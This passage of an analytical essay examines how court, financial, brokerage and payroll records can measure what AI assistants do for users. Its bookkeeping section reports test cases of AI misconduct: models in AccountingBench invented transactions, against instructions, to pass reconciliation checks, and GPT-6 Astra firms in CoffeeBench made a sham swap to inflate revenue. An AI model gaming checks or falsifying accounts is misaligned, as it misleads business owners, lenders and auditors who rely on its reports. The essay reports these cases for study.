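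The critique also cites the Great Recession, reporting a 42% increase in self-represented filings between 2008 and 2012. Law360 Pulse, citing data from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, reports a much smaller increase of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. In the series that Zhang and colleagues use, the self-represented share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. Hard times may bring more people to court without lawyers, but the share in that series never changed as much during those times as it has in the last few years.

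Political changes are harder to rule out as a cause. Georgetown Law notes that in 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation. This may have left more people to sue for themselves. Most of the increase that Zhang and colleagues measured came in fiscal 2025, with estimates of 0.3 points for 2023, 1.5 for 2024 and 6.6 for 2025. Comparison with prisoners would not remove this effect, because a retreat from consumer protection hardly affects prisoners' petitions. But these changes can't explain the whole rise. In civil rights cases, the self-represented share of plaintiffs averaged 26.1% from 2010 to 2022 and had reached 31.6% by fiscal 2024, which ended before the change of administration.

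Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Georgetown Law objects that detectors often mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI and that the accuracy study Shah and Levy cite did not test Pangram on legal text. Shah and Levy's sample provides such a test. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms can't explain the 18% it flagged in early 2026. Pangram may also miss paraphrased AI text, in which case the true rate would be higher.

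A more serious weakness is that the 1,600 complaints include many filed by lawyers, although the critique describes them all as self-represented filings. The test therefore shows that AI text is spreading through federal complaints, but not that AI led anyone to sue. Unreliable detection is a bigger problem for Cohen-Sasson's dismissal rates than for this test, because those rates depend on labelling individual complaints correctly.

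The increase is largest where plaintiffs must draft long documents and small in fields such as patents, so AI probably contributed to it. How much it contributed is uncertain, especially in 2025.

### More wins at a lower win rate

Suppose 1,000 people sue without a lawyer and 80 of them win. After an AI assistant makes drafting easier, 1,500 people sue and 105 win. The win rate has fallen from 8% to 7%, but 25 more people have won. If the first 1,000 people did as well as before, the rate fell only because the 500 newcomers won 5% of their cases.

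The totals could also be the same if the assistant harmed some people. If its bad advice reduced the first group's wins from 80 to 60, while the newcomers won 45, the docket would again show 105 wins in 1,500 cases. Cohen-Sasson points out that more filings can produce more wins without improving anyone's odds, and that some people value being heard even if they lose. But newcomers who did not win still spent time on their cases, and a federal case costs $405 to file unless the court waives the fee.

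People who would otherwise have hired a lawyer complicate the count further. Zhang and colleagues model someone with a claim worth *v* if it succeeds. A lawyer costs *p* and wins with probability *π*<sub>L</sub>. Alone, she wins with a lower probability, *π*<sub>S</sub>, and spends effort worth *d*<sub>0</sub> on drafting, which AI reduces by a fraction *a*. Representing herself is her best choice when

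(1 − *a*)*d*<sub>0</sub> / *π*<sub>S</sub> ≤ *v* ≤ (*p* − (1 − *a*)*d*<sub>0</sub>) / (*π*<sub>L</sub> − *π*<sub>S</sub>)

Plaintiffs represent themselves when their claims fall in a middle range, because smaller claims aren't worth the effort and larger ones justify a lawyer's fee for better odds. In a hypothetical case, a lawyer charges $10,000 and wins half the time, while the plaintiff alone wins one time in five and spends $3,000 worth of effort. She represents herself if her claim is worth between $15,000 and about $23,300. If AI halves the effort, the range widens to between $7,500 and about $28,300. People with smaller claims who would have given up, and people with larger ones who would have hired a lawyer, now represent themselves.

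Suppose someone with a $25,000 claim has a 50% chance of winning with a lawyer, at a cost of $10,000, and a 20% chance alone with AI, at a cost of $1,500. Her expected gain is $2,500 with the lawyer (0.5 × $25,000 − $10,000) and $3,500 with AI (0.2 × $25,000 − $1,500), so using AI leaves her $1,000 better off on average. Court records would show the lower chance of winning but not the fee she saved. This comparison assumes that she knows her chances, and a chatbot that overstates them could lead her to give up a lawyer she needed.

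There is no clear sign that many people have dropped their lawyers. Shah and Levy found that the number of cases with lawyers on both sides was roughly stable, although new cases of this kind could have replaced those that people decided to handle alone.

Counting wins also leaves out the burden on everyone else. Before AI, the average self-represented case generated 16.9 docket entries in its first 180 days, compared with 23.3 by mid-2025. Cases were not taking longer to finish, but Levy warns in 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* that the queue to enter the courts may grow.

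### Random assignment of legal help

Researchers have already run randomized trials of help from human lawyers. Greiner and Pattanayak's *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012) and their 2013 trial with Hennessy, *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, randomly assigned offers of representation and then compared case outcomes. Random assignment protects these trials from the group differences that weaken Cohen-Sasson's comparison.

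"Unbundled" help covers only part of a case, such as advice or drafting, so it is closer than full representation to what a chatbot provides. In the 2013 trial, both groups received unbundled help, and one group, chosen at random, was also offered full representation. The trial therefore could not show whether partial help is better than none. Shah and Levy cite the 2013 trial as evidence that legal help materially improves outcomes. Cohen-Sasson cites both trials to support the sceptical view that surface-level help does not reliably lead to legal gains. Both views could be right if full representation helps much more than partial help.

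A limited search found no randomized trial that gave litigants an AI assistant and followed their cases in court, although one may exist. The closest experiment it found tested help for the court. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students check default judgments in a simulated review, with and without an AI tool that cited its evidence. The tool cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34% on requirements that took extensive searching through documents. The experiment measured the accuracy of the review, so it does not show whether any litigant would have been better off.

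A trial could offer an assistant at random to people who contact a legal aid office, before they decide whether to sue. Researchers would divide each group's wins by the number of people in it, including those who never filed. If each group had 5,000 people, 80 wins without the assistant and 105 with it would be 16 and 21 wins per 1,000 people. This measure would show the gain even though the win rate per case was lower. Recruiting people who had already filed would be easier, but it could show only whether the assistant helped them in court, not whether it helped anyone file.

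## Financial statements and account data

Financial records differ widely in who prepares them, who checks them and how much discretion the preparer has. Often nobody outside a small firm looks at its monthly accounts, so they get less scrutiny than the documents in a lawsuit, which a defendant has good reason to challenge.

| Record | Who prepares it | Who checks it | What the preparer can choose |
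|---|---|---|---|
| Bank and brokerage transactions | The bank or broker | The customer and the other party to the payment or trade | Almost nothing about amounts and dates |
| Credit file | A credit bureau, from lenders' reports | Borrowers who dispute an entry | Whether and when lenders report a late payment |
| Tax return | The taxpayer or a hired preparer | The tax authority, closely in only a small share of cases | Which costs to claim and, within the rules, when to count income |
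| Management accounts (a firm's reports for its own use) | The firm's staff or software | Often nobody outside the firm | When to count sales and costs, and how to classify them |
| Audited statements | The firm's managers | An independent auditor, who tests samples | Estimates, such as how many customers will never pay |

An assistant can alter a profit figure more easily than a record of a payment. A bank logs only an amount and a date, but calculating profit requires someone to decide which month a sale belongs to and whether a new laptop is an expense or an asset. An audit limits these choices without removing them, and *AuditBench*, a test of how well language models audit accounts, notes that human auditors frequently miss errors. But bank data don't show why a firm's balance rose. The firm may have followed good advice or taken out a loan.

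### A sale recorded a month early

Suppose the owner of a small office-furniture company asks an assistant for business advice and also lets it keep the books. This is realistic, since Anthropic's *Claude for small business* offers to close a firm's books (finalize its accounts for a period).

In March a school orders desks for $12,000 from a company that bought them for $7,000. The company delivers them on 3 April and the school pays on 10 May. Under accrual accounting, a firm counts a sale when it delivers the goods, even if the customer pays later, so the $5,000 profit belongs to April. The company's AI assistant finds the order confirmation and records the sale on 31 March, which puts the profit in the wrong month.

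| | March profit | April profit | Both months | Cash on 31 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale recorded on delivery | $8,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| Sale recorded a month early | $13,000 | $3,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 |

Someone who looked only at March would see profit 63% higher than it should be and might credit the assistant's advice. If the advice had no effect, the realized benefit is zero and *d* is $5,000.

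The cash is the same in both rows because the school has not paid yet. Leaving aside loans, equipment, taxes and the owner's withdrawals,

profit = change in cash + change in what customers owe + change in stock − change in what the firm owes suppliers

The early entry adds $12,000 to what customers owe and removes $7,000 of stock, so it records $5,000 of profit but no cash. A gap like this between profit and cash is a warning sign, but a genuine March sale on credit would produce the same gap. A reader can't tell the two apart from the bank statement, which shows $12,000 arriving in May either way.

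Records of the goods can show that the seller recorded the sale of the desks to the school before delivering them. The delivery note is dated April, and a stock count on 31 March would include desks that the books no longer list. The school's accounts should also show the purchase in April.

People sometimes make this kind of entry on purpose. The accounting writer Steven Bragg says in *How to Create Fraudulent Financial Statements* that the classic way to inflate sales is to hold the books open past the end of the month. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Committing bookkeeping fraud using false statements* (2021), owners and managers are generally the ones who do it, to please investors or lenders. An assistant could make the same entry by misreading a date.

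Timing errors matter less over longer periods. If every month the assistant records a sale with a $5,000 profit that belongs to the next month, each month after the first gains one sale and loses another. Total profit for the year is then only $5,000 too high, or about $417 a month. An annual tax return would therefore be much less distorted than the March accounts, provided the owner or a preparer hadn't copied other mistakes into it from the books.

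Firms can inflate their reported revenue with sales that have no substance. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated economy of coffee firms run by language models, two firms run by GPT-6 Astra had revenue targets. Each sold the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and booked $30,000 in revenue. Such a swap can also raise profit under accrual accounting, because each firm records the coffee it bought as stock at the inflated price and counts no expense until it sells that coffee. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran one of the two firms instead, it refused the swap.

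Checking that invoices were paid would catch many sales like these, but not all. The Journal of Accountancy describes managers who send a firm's own cash through a third party and back, so that a fictitious invoice appears to have been paid. The bank's records of these transfers are accurate, but they make the firm's sales look higher than they are.

### How errors enter the books

In AccountingBench, a 2025 test, the New York company Penrose had language models close a real software company's books month by month for a year and compared the results with a human accountant's. *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), in Public Accountant, reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month but were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

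The models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before correctly interpreting the source data. They then had trouble undoing these mistakes, and later entries built on them. Penrose also required the books to pass reconciliation checks, which compare the firm's ledger with outside balances such as the bank's. In a passage of its write-up quoted on the discussion site frontpage, Penrose explains that models could pass by inventing transactions or bringing in unrelated ones, although their instructions forbade it. For example, if a ledger is $800 short because it omits a supplier's refund, an invented $800 sale will close the gap and the check will pass, but revenue will be $800 too high.

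Penrose works on AI for accounting, so it could benefit commercially from evidence that general-purpose models do the job badly. Its test also covered only one company and used models that are more than a year old.

Tests from 2026 suggest that the problem has shrunk but not gone away. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions, at ten invented companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. Each model tried each task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right all eight times. Mercor built the test with Ramp, which has its own accounting agent. The test covers each company at a single month-end, so it can't show whether errors still build up over a year.

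Vendors' tests of short, separate tasks produce much higher scores. In DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), the best models passed 91.1% of 101 tasks. DualEntry sells accounting software, and its test saves each answer as a draft instead of posting it to the books, so one mistake cannot affect the next task. Even a 91.1% success rate would leave errors in most firms' accounts. If a month's accounts required 50 such tasks and success on each were independent, the chance of getting all 50 right would be 0.911⁵⁰, or about 1%.

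Models now get most of the amounts right and make more of their mistakes in deciding how to record them. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) tests models on entries for cryptocurrency transactions. Counting the best of each model's three tries, the amounts were correct 97.8% of the time. But no model produced a fully correct entry within three tries in more than 57% of cases, mainly because models chose the wrong account or left out a line. Such errors are hard to spot from outside. For example, a firm that records a $3,000 machine as an ordinary expense will report the wrong profit even though its bank balance is correct.

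Human bookkeepers make mistakes too. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that five general-purpose models classified 2,000 transactions more accurately than outsourced accountants did, although Digits sells a competing product, which ranks first in the report. Public Accountant describes a study by researchers at Stanford and MIT in which accountants who used AI bookkeeping tools finished the month's accounts 7.5 days sooner, with no loss of quality and 12% more detail in their ledgers.

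More accurate books help a firm, but they can mislead a study. If the assistant finds costs that the owner used to forget, reported profit falls even though the business hasn't changed. AI-written clinical notes cause the same problem when they list illnesses that doctors used to leave out. To test whether an assistant's advice raised profits, a researcher could have one independent bookkeeper prepare the accounts of both groups of firms. It would be cheaper to rebuild the accounts of a random sample of firms from bank statements, invoices and delivery notes.

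### Business advice in Kenya

Many small businesses have no formal accounts, so researchers usually ask the owners how the business is doing. Otis, Clarke and colleagues used this approach in an early experiment, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). They randomly gave some Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a business assistant powered by GPT-4, then compared their revenues and profits with those of the other entrepreneurs. The experiment lasted five months, and the 2024 version of the paper covers 640 entrepreneurs.

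The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds no statistically significant average effect on revenues or profits. But entrepreneurs whose businesses were doing poorly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses were doing well may have done over 15% better. If the two groups were equal in size, these estimates would average to a gain of about 2.5%, which could easily go undetected in a study of a few hundred volatile businesses.

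The split in a randomized comparison can't be explained by the fact that weak businesses often recover and strong ones often slip back, because that happens with or without an assistant. The two kinds of entrepreneur asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose to follow different parts of it. Someone who already runs a good business may be better at recognizing which of five suggestions would lose money.

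The study's outcomes were probably self-reported, since the online appendix by Otis and colleagues has a section on survey questions and measurement. An owner asked for last month's sales has to give a figure rather than rate the assistant, but the assistant could have changed that figure without changing the business. An owner who has discussed costs with it for months may start subtracting rent from her profit, and one who likes it may remember the month as better than it was. If these errors moved reported profit by 10%, they would be as large as the loss among the weaker businesses. Researchers could have checked revenue against mobile-money or bank statements, at least for businesses whose customers don't pay in cash.

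Online platforms record sales as they happen, so the data don't depend on owners' memories. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and Zhang (2025) used sales as the outcome in randomized experiments with millions of users and products at a large cross-border online retailer. Data on this scale allow far more precise estimates than a few hundred interviews. Sales are good evidence of what the seller gained, before costs, but weaker evidence that the shopper gained, because a sale counts in full even if the buyer later regrets it, as many participants in the experiment by Liang and colleagues did.

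### Investment advice and brokerage records

Brokerage records can show both the advice clients received and its result. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018) studied an automated adviser that a brokerage firm in India offered its clients years before ChatGPT. The program used past prices to calculate how much of each stock a client should hold for the best balance between expected return and risk. Clients could make all the recommended trades with one click or ignore the advice, and the broker's files showed which they had done.

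Clients who owned few stocks gained the most. Among those with fewer than five, the tool increased the number of stocks they held, reduced their portfolios' volatility and improved their returns. Clients with more than ten stocks traded more afterwards but earned no better returns on average.

Simple mathematics explains much of this difference. Suppose a portfolio has *n* stocks in equal amounts, each with volatility *σ* (the standard deviation of its yearly return), and every pair has correlation *ρ*. The volatility of the portfolio is

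*σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If *σ* is 40% and *ρ* is 0.25, a portfolio of two stocks has a volatility of 31.6%, compared with 22.8% for ten stocks and 21.4% for twenty. Going from two stocks to ten removes much more risk than going from ten to twenty.

A researcher who looked only at account balances would miss this benefit and might find false ones. In a year when the whole market rises, nearly everyone who follows an assistant's advice makes money, as does nearly everyone who doesn't. Subtracting the market's return deals with that. It doesn't deal with risk, because an adviser can beat a rising market just by recommending stocks that swing more widely. The usual correction is

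*α* = *r* − [*r*<sub>f</sub> + *β*(*r*<sub>m</sub> − *r*<sub>f</sub>)]

Here *r* is the investor's return, *r*<sub>m</sub> is the market's and *r*<sub>f</sub> is the return on a safe asset such as a government bill. *β* is how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. Suppose an investor earns 14% in a year when the market returns 12% and the safe asset 4%, and her *β* is 1.5. She beat the market by 2 points, but a portfolio that risky should have earned 4 + 1.5 × (12 − 4) = 16%, so her *α* is −2 points. In a year when the market fell, she would probably have lost more than other investors.

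In the Indian study, the less diversified clients' returns improved relative to the market while their volatility fell, so extra risk is an unlikely explanation for the gain. Volatility is also much easier to measure than returns. If one investor's returns have a yearly volatility of 20%, it would take 400 years of data for a true gain of 2 percentage points a year to reach twice its standard error. Pooling thousands of investors shortens the time needed considerably, but by less than their number suggests, because they own many of the same stocks.

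Clients chose whether to use the tool, and those who did already had more money invested and traded more. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore looked at days when the firm's human advisers phoned clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who did not pick up and did not use it in the next 30 days. This is better than comparing users with everyone else, because missing a call is partly luck. But it leaves out clients who answered and declined, whom an intention-to-treat analysis would have kept. Clients who agreed may also have recently become more interested in their investments.

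The results confirmed the earlier pattern. The well-diversified clients also paid more in trading fees, which went to the firm whose advisers had phoned to recommend the tool, but their returns were essentially flat. Unless those returns were already net of fees, the tool left these clients with less risk and slightly less money.

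## Employer and payroll data

When the Indian brokerage's well-diversified clients started using its tool, the firm earned more in fees, but the clients' returns did not change. The same question of who gains applies to employers' records, because the worker uses the assistant, the employer pays for it and the customer gets the work.

| Record that rises | Worker | Employer | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
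| Activity, such as messages sent or code submitted | May look busier | Gains only if the activity leads to something it can use or sell | Gains nothing yet |
| Results, such as sales, software releases or resolved cases | Gains if pay depends on results | Usually gains | Gains if the product or answer is good |
| Appraisals | Gains if they bring a bonus or promotion | Gains only if they are accurate | Gains nothing directly |
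| Pay | Gains | Pays more, which is worthwhile if the work is worth more | May face higher prices |
| Employment | Gains if she wanted the job | Gains if new staff bring in more than they cost | May get faster service |

Suppose a support agent earns $160 a day and closes 40 cases, or 50 with an AI assistant. The labour cost of a case falls from $4.00 to $3.20. If her pay stays the same, the employer keeps the whole saving and the payroll data don't change. If the extra ten customers got wrong answers and have to call again, they are worse off and the employer has gained little, but the case log still shows 50 closed cases.

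### Twice as many code submissions

Software companies keep unusually detailed activity logs. Developers submit code changes in bundles called pull requests, and merging a pull request adds its changes to the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

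AI may not account for the whole increase. Other things changed at the company over the same months, and early adopters were already submitting far more than their colleagues before they used AI. He and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, with employees whose AI use stayed the same as the comparison group. Their main estimate is that AI, at the level of use in April 2026, increased submissions by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. AI probably raised submissions, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

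The rates used to measure quality changed little. The company merged 91% of submissions early on and 85% later, which the study describes as essentially flat. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of submissions than before. But if the two merge rates apply to the first and last months above, the average developer's unmerged submissions rose from about 2 a month to between 6 and 7.

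Merging also became a weaker test of quality. The share of submissions that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of submissions to 84%. A steady merge rate is good evidence of steady quality only if reviewers are as strict as they used to be. Reverts are better evidence, but they depend on someone noticing a fault, and people were reviewing a smaller share of submissions.

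The company had announced its target, so He and colleagues checked whether developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces. The developers were not doing this, as the median submission grew from 35 lines to 61. Larger submissions are still weak evidence of value, because a coding assistant makes extra lines easy to produce. The employer's spending on one of the tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure works out to roughly $19 per pull request. He and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not show what the added code was worth.

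### From code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured later stages of software development. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and used Microsoft's internal data to help date when each one adopted an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the week of adoption might have been using it privately. Coding might have grown between the two years for other reasons, so they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check.

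| Stage | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

These figures combine autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer and agents that work alone. The gain is 180% in commits, the measure of coding activity that Demirer and colleagues emphasize, and 30% in releases. Eastwood writes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents can't release software themselves.

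Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store but very little on SourceForge. Total use of apps in their first three months after launch did not increase in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

The study's explanation for the shrinking gains is that people still have to review the code, test the product and decide when to release it. It estimates how easily AI output can replace this human effort, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version of its model, with only one stage, shows what such a low value implies. Let *A* be the amount of code arriving at the stage and *H* the human work available there, with both equal to 1 before AI and given equal weight. Output is then

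*Q* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)<sup>−1/3</sup>

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, *Q* rises only to 1.24. Even with an unlimited supply of code, *Q* would never exceed 1.26.

Both studies measured pull requests and found roughly similar increases, to 2.09 times the baseline at the company and 2.5 times in the GitHub data. A manager who measured only pull requests would report that AI had at least doubled productivity. One who counted releases would report a gain of 30%, and one who counted app use would report no gain. All three reports could be correct, but only app use is direct evidence about customers.

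He and colleagues did not measure releases, so the company may have done better or worse than the GitHub developers. It also sells software to businesses, and the app marketplaces cover little of that part of the industry. Downloads, the last measure in the chain, are not always the best one, because they depend on advertising and luck as well as on the product. A repaired fault can also help thousands of existing users without attracting a new one.

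### Chatbots and pay in Denmark

Pay is closer to what workers themselves gain. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked about 25,000 survey responses from late 2024 to official registers of earnings and hours. The respondents were Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers.

After ChatGPT's release, chatbot users' earnings and hours changed by about as much as other people's. Two years after the release, the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar people who had neither used a chatbot nor had that encouragement, and other users earned about 4% more, but these gaps existed before the release.

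That result is precise given how much individual earnings vary. Even among similar workers, changes in earnings had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. With 12,500 people in each of two groups, the difference between the groups' average changes would have a standard error of 30 × √(2/12,500), or about 0.4 points. The actual estimates are less precise, partly because people in the same workplace resemble each other and partly because the analysis allows for the possibility that users' earnings were already on a different trend.

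Users reported larger benefits than appear in the registers. In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, supplied a chatbot and trained staff to use it, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no detectable change in earnings even among people who reported savings that large. Users' reports about their pay agreed with the registers, as 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected it.

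About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks, while fewer than 10% said they took extra breaks or leisure. If these reports are accurate, employers probably received much of the benefit. Workers may have gained in ways that a payroll register does not record, such as easier or more interesting work, or they may have overestimated the time they saved.

A small pay rise also remains possible. The current version of the study rules out earnings effects above 2%. An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects above 1% and put the average time saving at 3%. If employers passed a third of that saving on to workers, pay would rise by 1%, which the current estimates can't exclude.

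In the registers, chatbot users were more likely than others to have moved into a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than the earnings of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them learn unfamiliar work, or people who had just changed occupation may have found chatbots especially useful. The registers used in the study end in December 2024, before coding agents became widely available, so the study could not detect any effects of newer tools.

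### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. The records came from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. They don't show who used AI, so the study sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could take over or speed up.

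Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Had it also grown by 10% in the exposed jobs, it would have reached 110% of its starting level instead of falling to 89%, a shortfall of 19% (1 − 89/110). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, base pay did not change in a similar way, and the study finds no sign of job losses across the economy. Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than letting many more go.

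Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for each occupation's education requirements. It is also larger in ADP's data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's summary of the update, traces the difference from the surveys mainly to education, health care and public administration.

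The main objection is that jobs exposed to AI began to deteriorate before ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses US unemployment insurance records up to October 2025. People in exposed occupations usually have a lower risk of claiming unemployment benefits than people in jobs like construction. That gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before the release, and the risk levelled off afterwards. The change tracked interest rates, which rose quickly in 2022. When Frank and colleagues allowed rates to affect exposed occupations differently, exposure after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

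Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap among young workers kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They also find that exposed occupations had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline did more than reverse pandemic-era changes.

The two studies partly describe different people. Someone who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, while the ADP gap comes mostly from young people whom firms did not hire. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. This gap also opened before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have started the decline. But the LinkedIn job data end in December 2024, so they can't explain why the ADP gap grew from 15% to 19% after July 2025.

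Denmark offers a more direct test, because Humlum and Vestergaard know which employers encouraged chatbots. Young workers' share of employment fell there too, by about 0.6 percentage points. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots could account for at most about 0.14 points of that decline. Employers without chatbots may still have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, and comparing adopters with non-adopters would not capture those cuts.

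### Why exposure cannot show who benefited

Everyone in an occupation has the same exposure score, so the score can't show whether an assistant helped a particular person. Two paralegals have the same score even if one uses an assistant all day and the other never opens it. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) note in their research review, *AI and jobs*, that exposure scores measure whether AI could do a task and don't account for the costs, laws and habits that determine whether anyone uses it. They also conclude that it is unclear whether exposure is good or bad for workers.

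Suppose an assistant lets an experienced paralegal do the work of two people. She gets a raise, and her firm decides not to hire a graduate. The occupation's employment figures would reflect the job the graduate didn't get, even if the graduate had never used the assistant, but not the paralegal's gain from using it.

Average pay can mislead in the other direction. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations. This is compatible with the ADP study. An occupation's average pay can rise even if nobody gets a raise. If 40 junior employees earn $40,000 each and 60 senior employees earn $70,000 each, the average is $58,000. If the number of junior employees falls to 20 and nobody's salary changes, the average rises by nearly 8%, to $62,500.

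Better statistics on occupations would not solve this, because a researcher needs to know who used the assistant and how their pay and employment changed compared with those of similar people who did not use it. The Danish study makes this comparison, although workers and employers chose for themselves whether to adopt chatbots.

### Applications and appraisals written with AI

Some employer records are judgements about people, such as a recruiter's decision about whom to interview or a manager's rating of a year's work. Both rely heavily on text that an assistant may have written.

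A cover letter used to be informative partly because a good one took effort and skill. Suppose half of all applicants are strong, and 80% of strong applicants but only 20% of weak ones write a well-tailored letter. A recruiter who sees such a letter can be 80% confident that the applicant is strong. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 85%, the same letter justifies only 53% confidence (0.95/(0.95 + 0.85)). This change helps weak applicants and hurts strong ones, at least until recruiters rely on something else.

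An interview benefits an applicant who wanted the job, whoever drafted her letter. But it is poor evidence that she would do the job well. When interviews are used to measure that, *d*, the part of a record that access to the assistant adds directly, is above zero. Whether she is still in the job a year later, and at what salary, would be better evidence.

Applicants also compete, which can make an assistant look more useful than it is. For example, a trial might give an assistant to half the applicants for jobs with ten interview places in total. If the assisted half gets six places and the other half gets four, the trial will show 50% more interviews with the assistant. But there are still only ten interviews, and the advantage would disappear if every applicant had the same assistant.

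Employers also use AI in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, citing Wiles and Horton (2025), note that this may lead employers to post more jobs that they are less intent on filling. An applicant whose AI assistant improved her letters could then get fewer replies, and a researcher who counted replies per application might wrongly conclude that the assistant had hurt the applicant's chances.

Appraisals have a similar weakness. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that some gains in experiments may come from "passive pasting", in which workers hand in AI output unchanged. A pasted report may be useful if the employer only needs the document. But a manager who takes it as evidence of the worker's judgement may promote her to a job where she has to catch the assistant's mistakes.

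By April 2026, the software company that He and colleagues studied attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, and automated reviewers looked at 84%. An appraisal based on merged pull requests would therefore have rested largely on work that AI had written and checked. AI also affected how the pull requests were classified. He and colleagues sorted them into new features, repairs and maintenance partly by title, and they caution that AI tools write titles in a more uniform format than developers do.

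Managers can reduce the effect of AI-written self-assessments on ratings by asking people to explain their work without the assistant, or by comparing ratings with results the assistant did not write up, such as how many customers had to call again. A researcher also has to decide whose benefit an appraisal is supposed to measure. Suppose an AI-drafted self-assessment raises a worker's rating and brings her a $2,000 bonus. The payroll file will correctly show her gain, but if her work is no better than before, her employer has paid $2,000 for nothing or, if bonuses come from a fixed pool, her colleagues have lost what she gained.

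## People, events and benefits that records miss

A payroll file may be accurate about everyone on it but leave out other users of the same assistant, such as a street trader who uses it to set her prices. Even for the people records cover, some events are too rare for a study to compare, and some benefits, such as understanding a diagnosis, are never recorded. Leaving people out limits whom a result applies to, and rare events make the result imprecise. Unrecorded benefits can make a useful assistant look useless, even in a large study.

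### People outside the records

School records leave out adults who study on their own, insurance claims leave out the uninsured, and payroll files leave out people who work for cash. Court dockets leave out everyone who settles a dispute privately or gives up. People who refuse to let researchers link their records are missing too.

The reason someone is missing from the records may also affect how much an assistant helps her. A woman without insurance may have nobody else to ask, so an assistant's advice could help or harm her more than it would a woman who uses it to check what her regular doctor told her.

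Let *c* be the share of users whom the records cover, *t*<sub>C</sub> the average effect on them and *t*<sub>M</sub> the average effect on the people who are missing. The effect on all users is

*t* = *c* *t*<sub>C</sub> + (1 − *c*)*t*<sub>M</sub>

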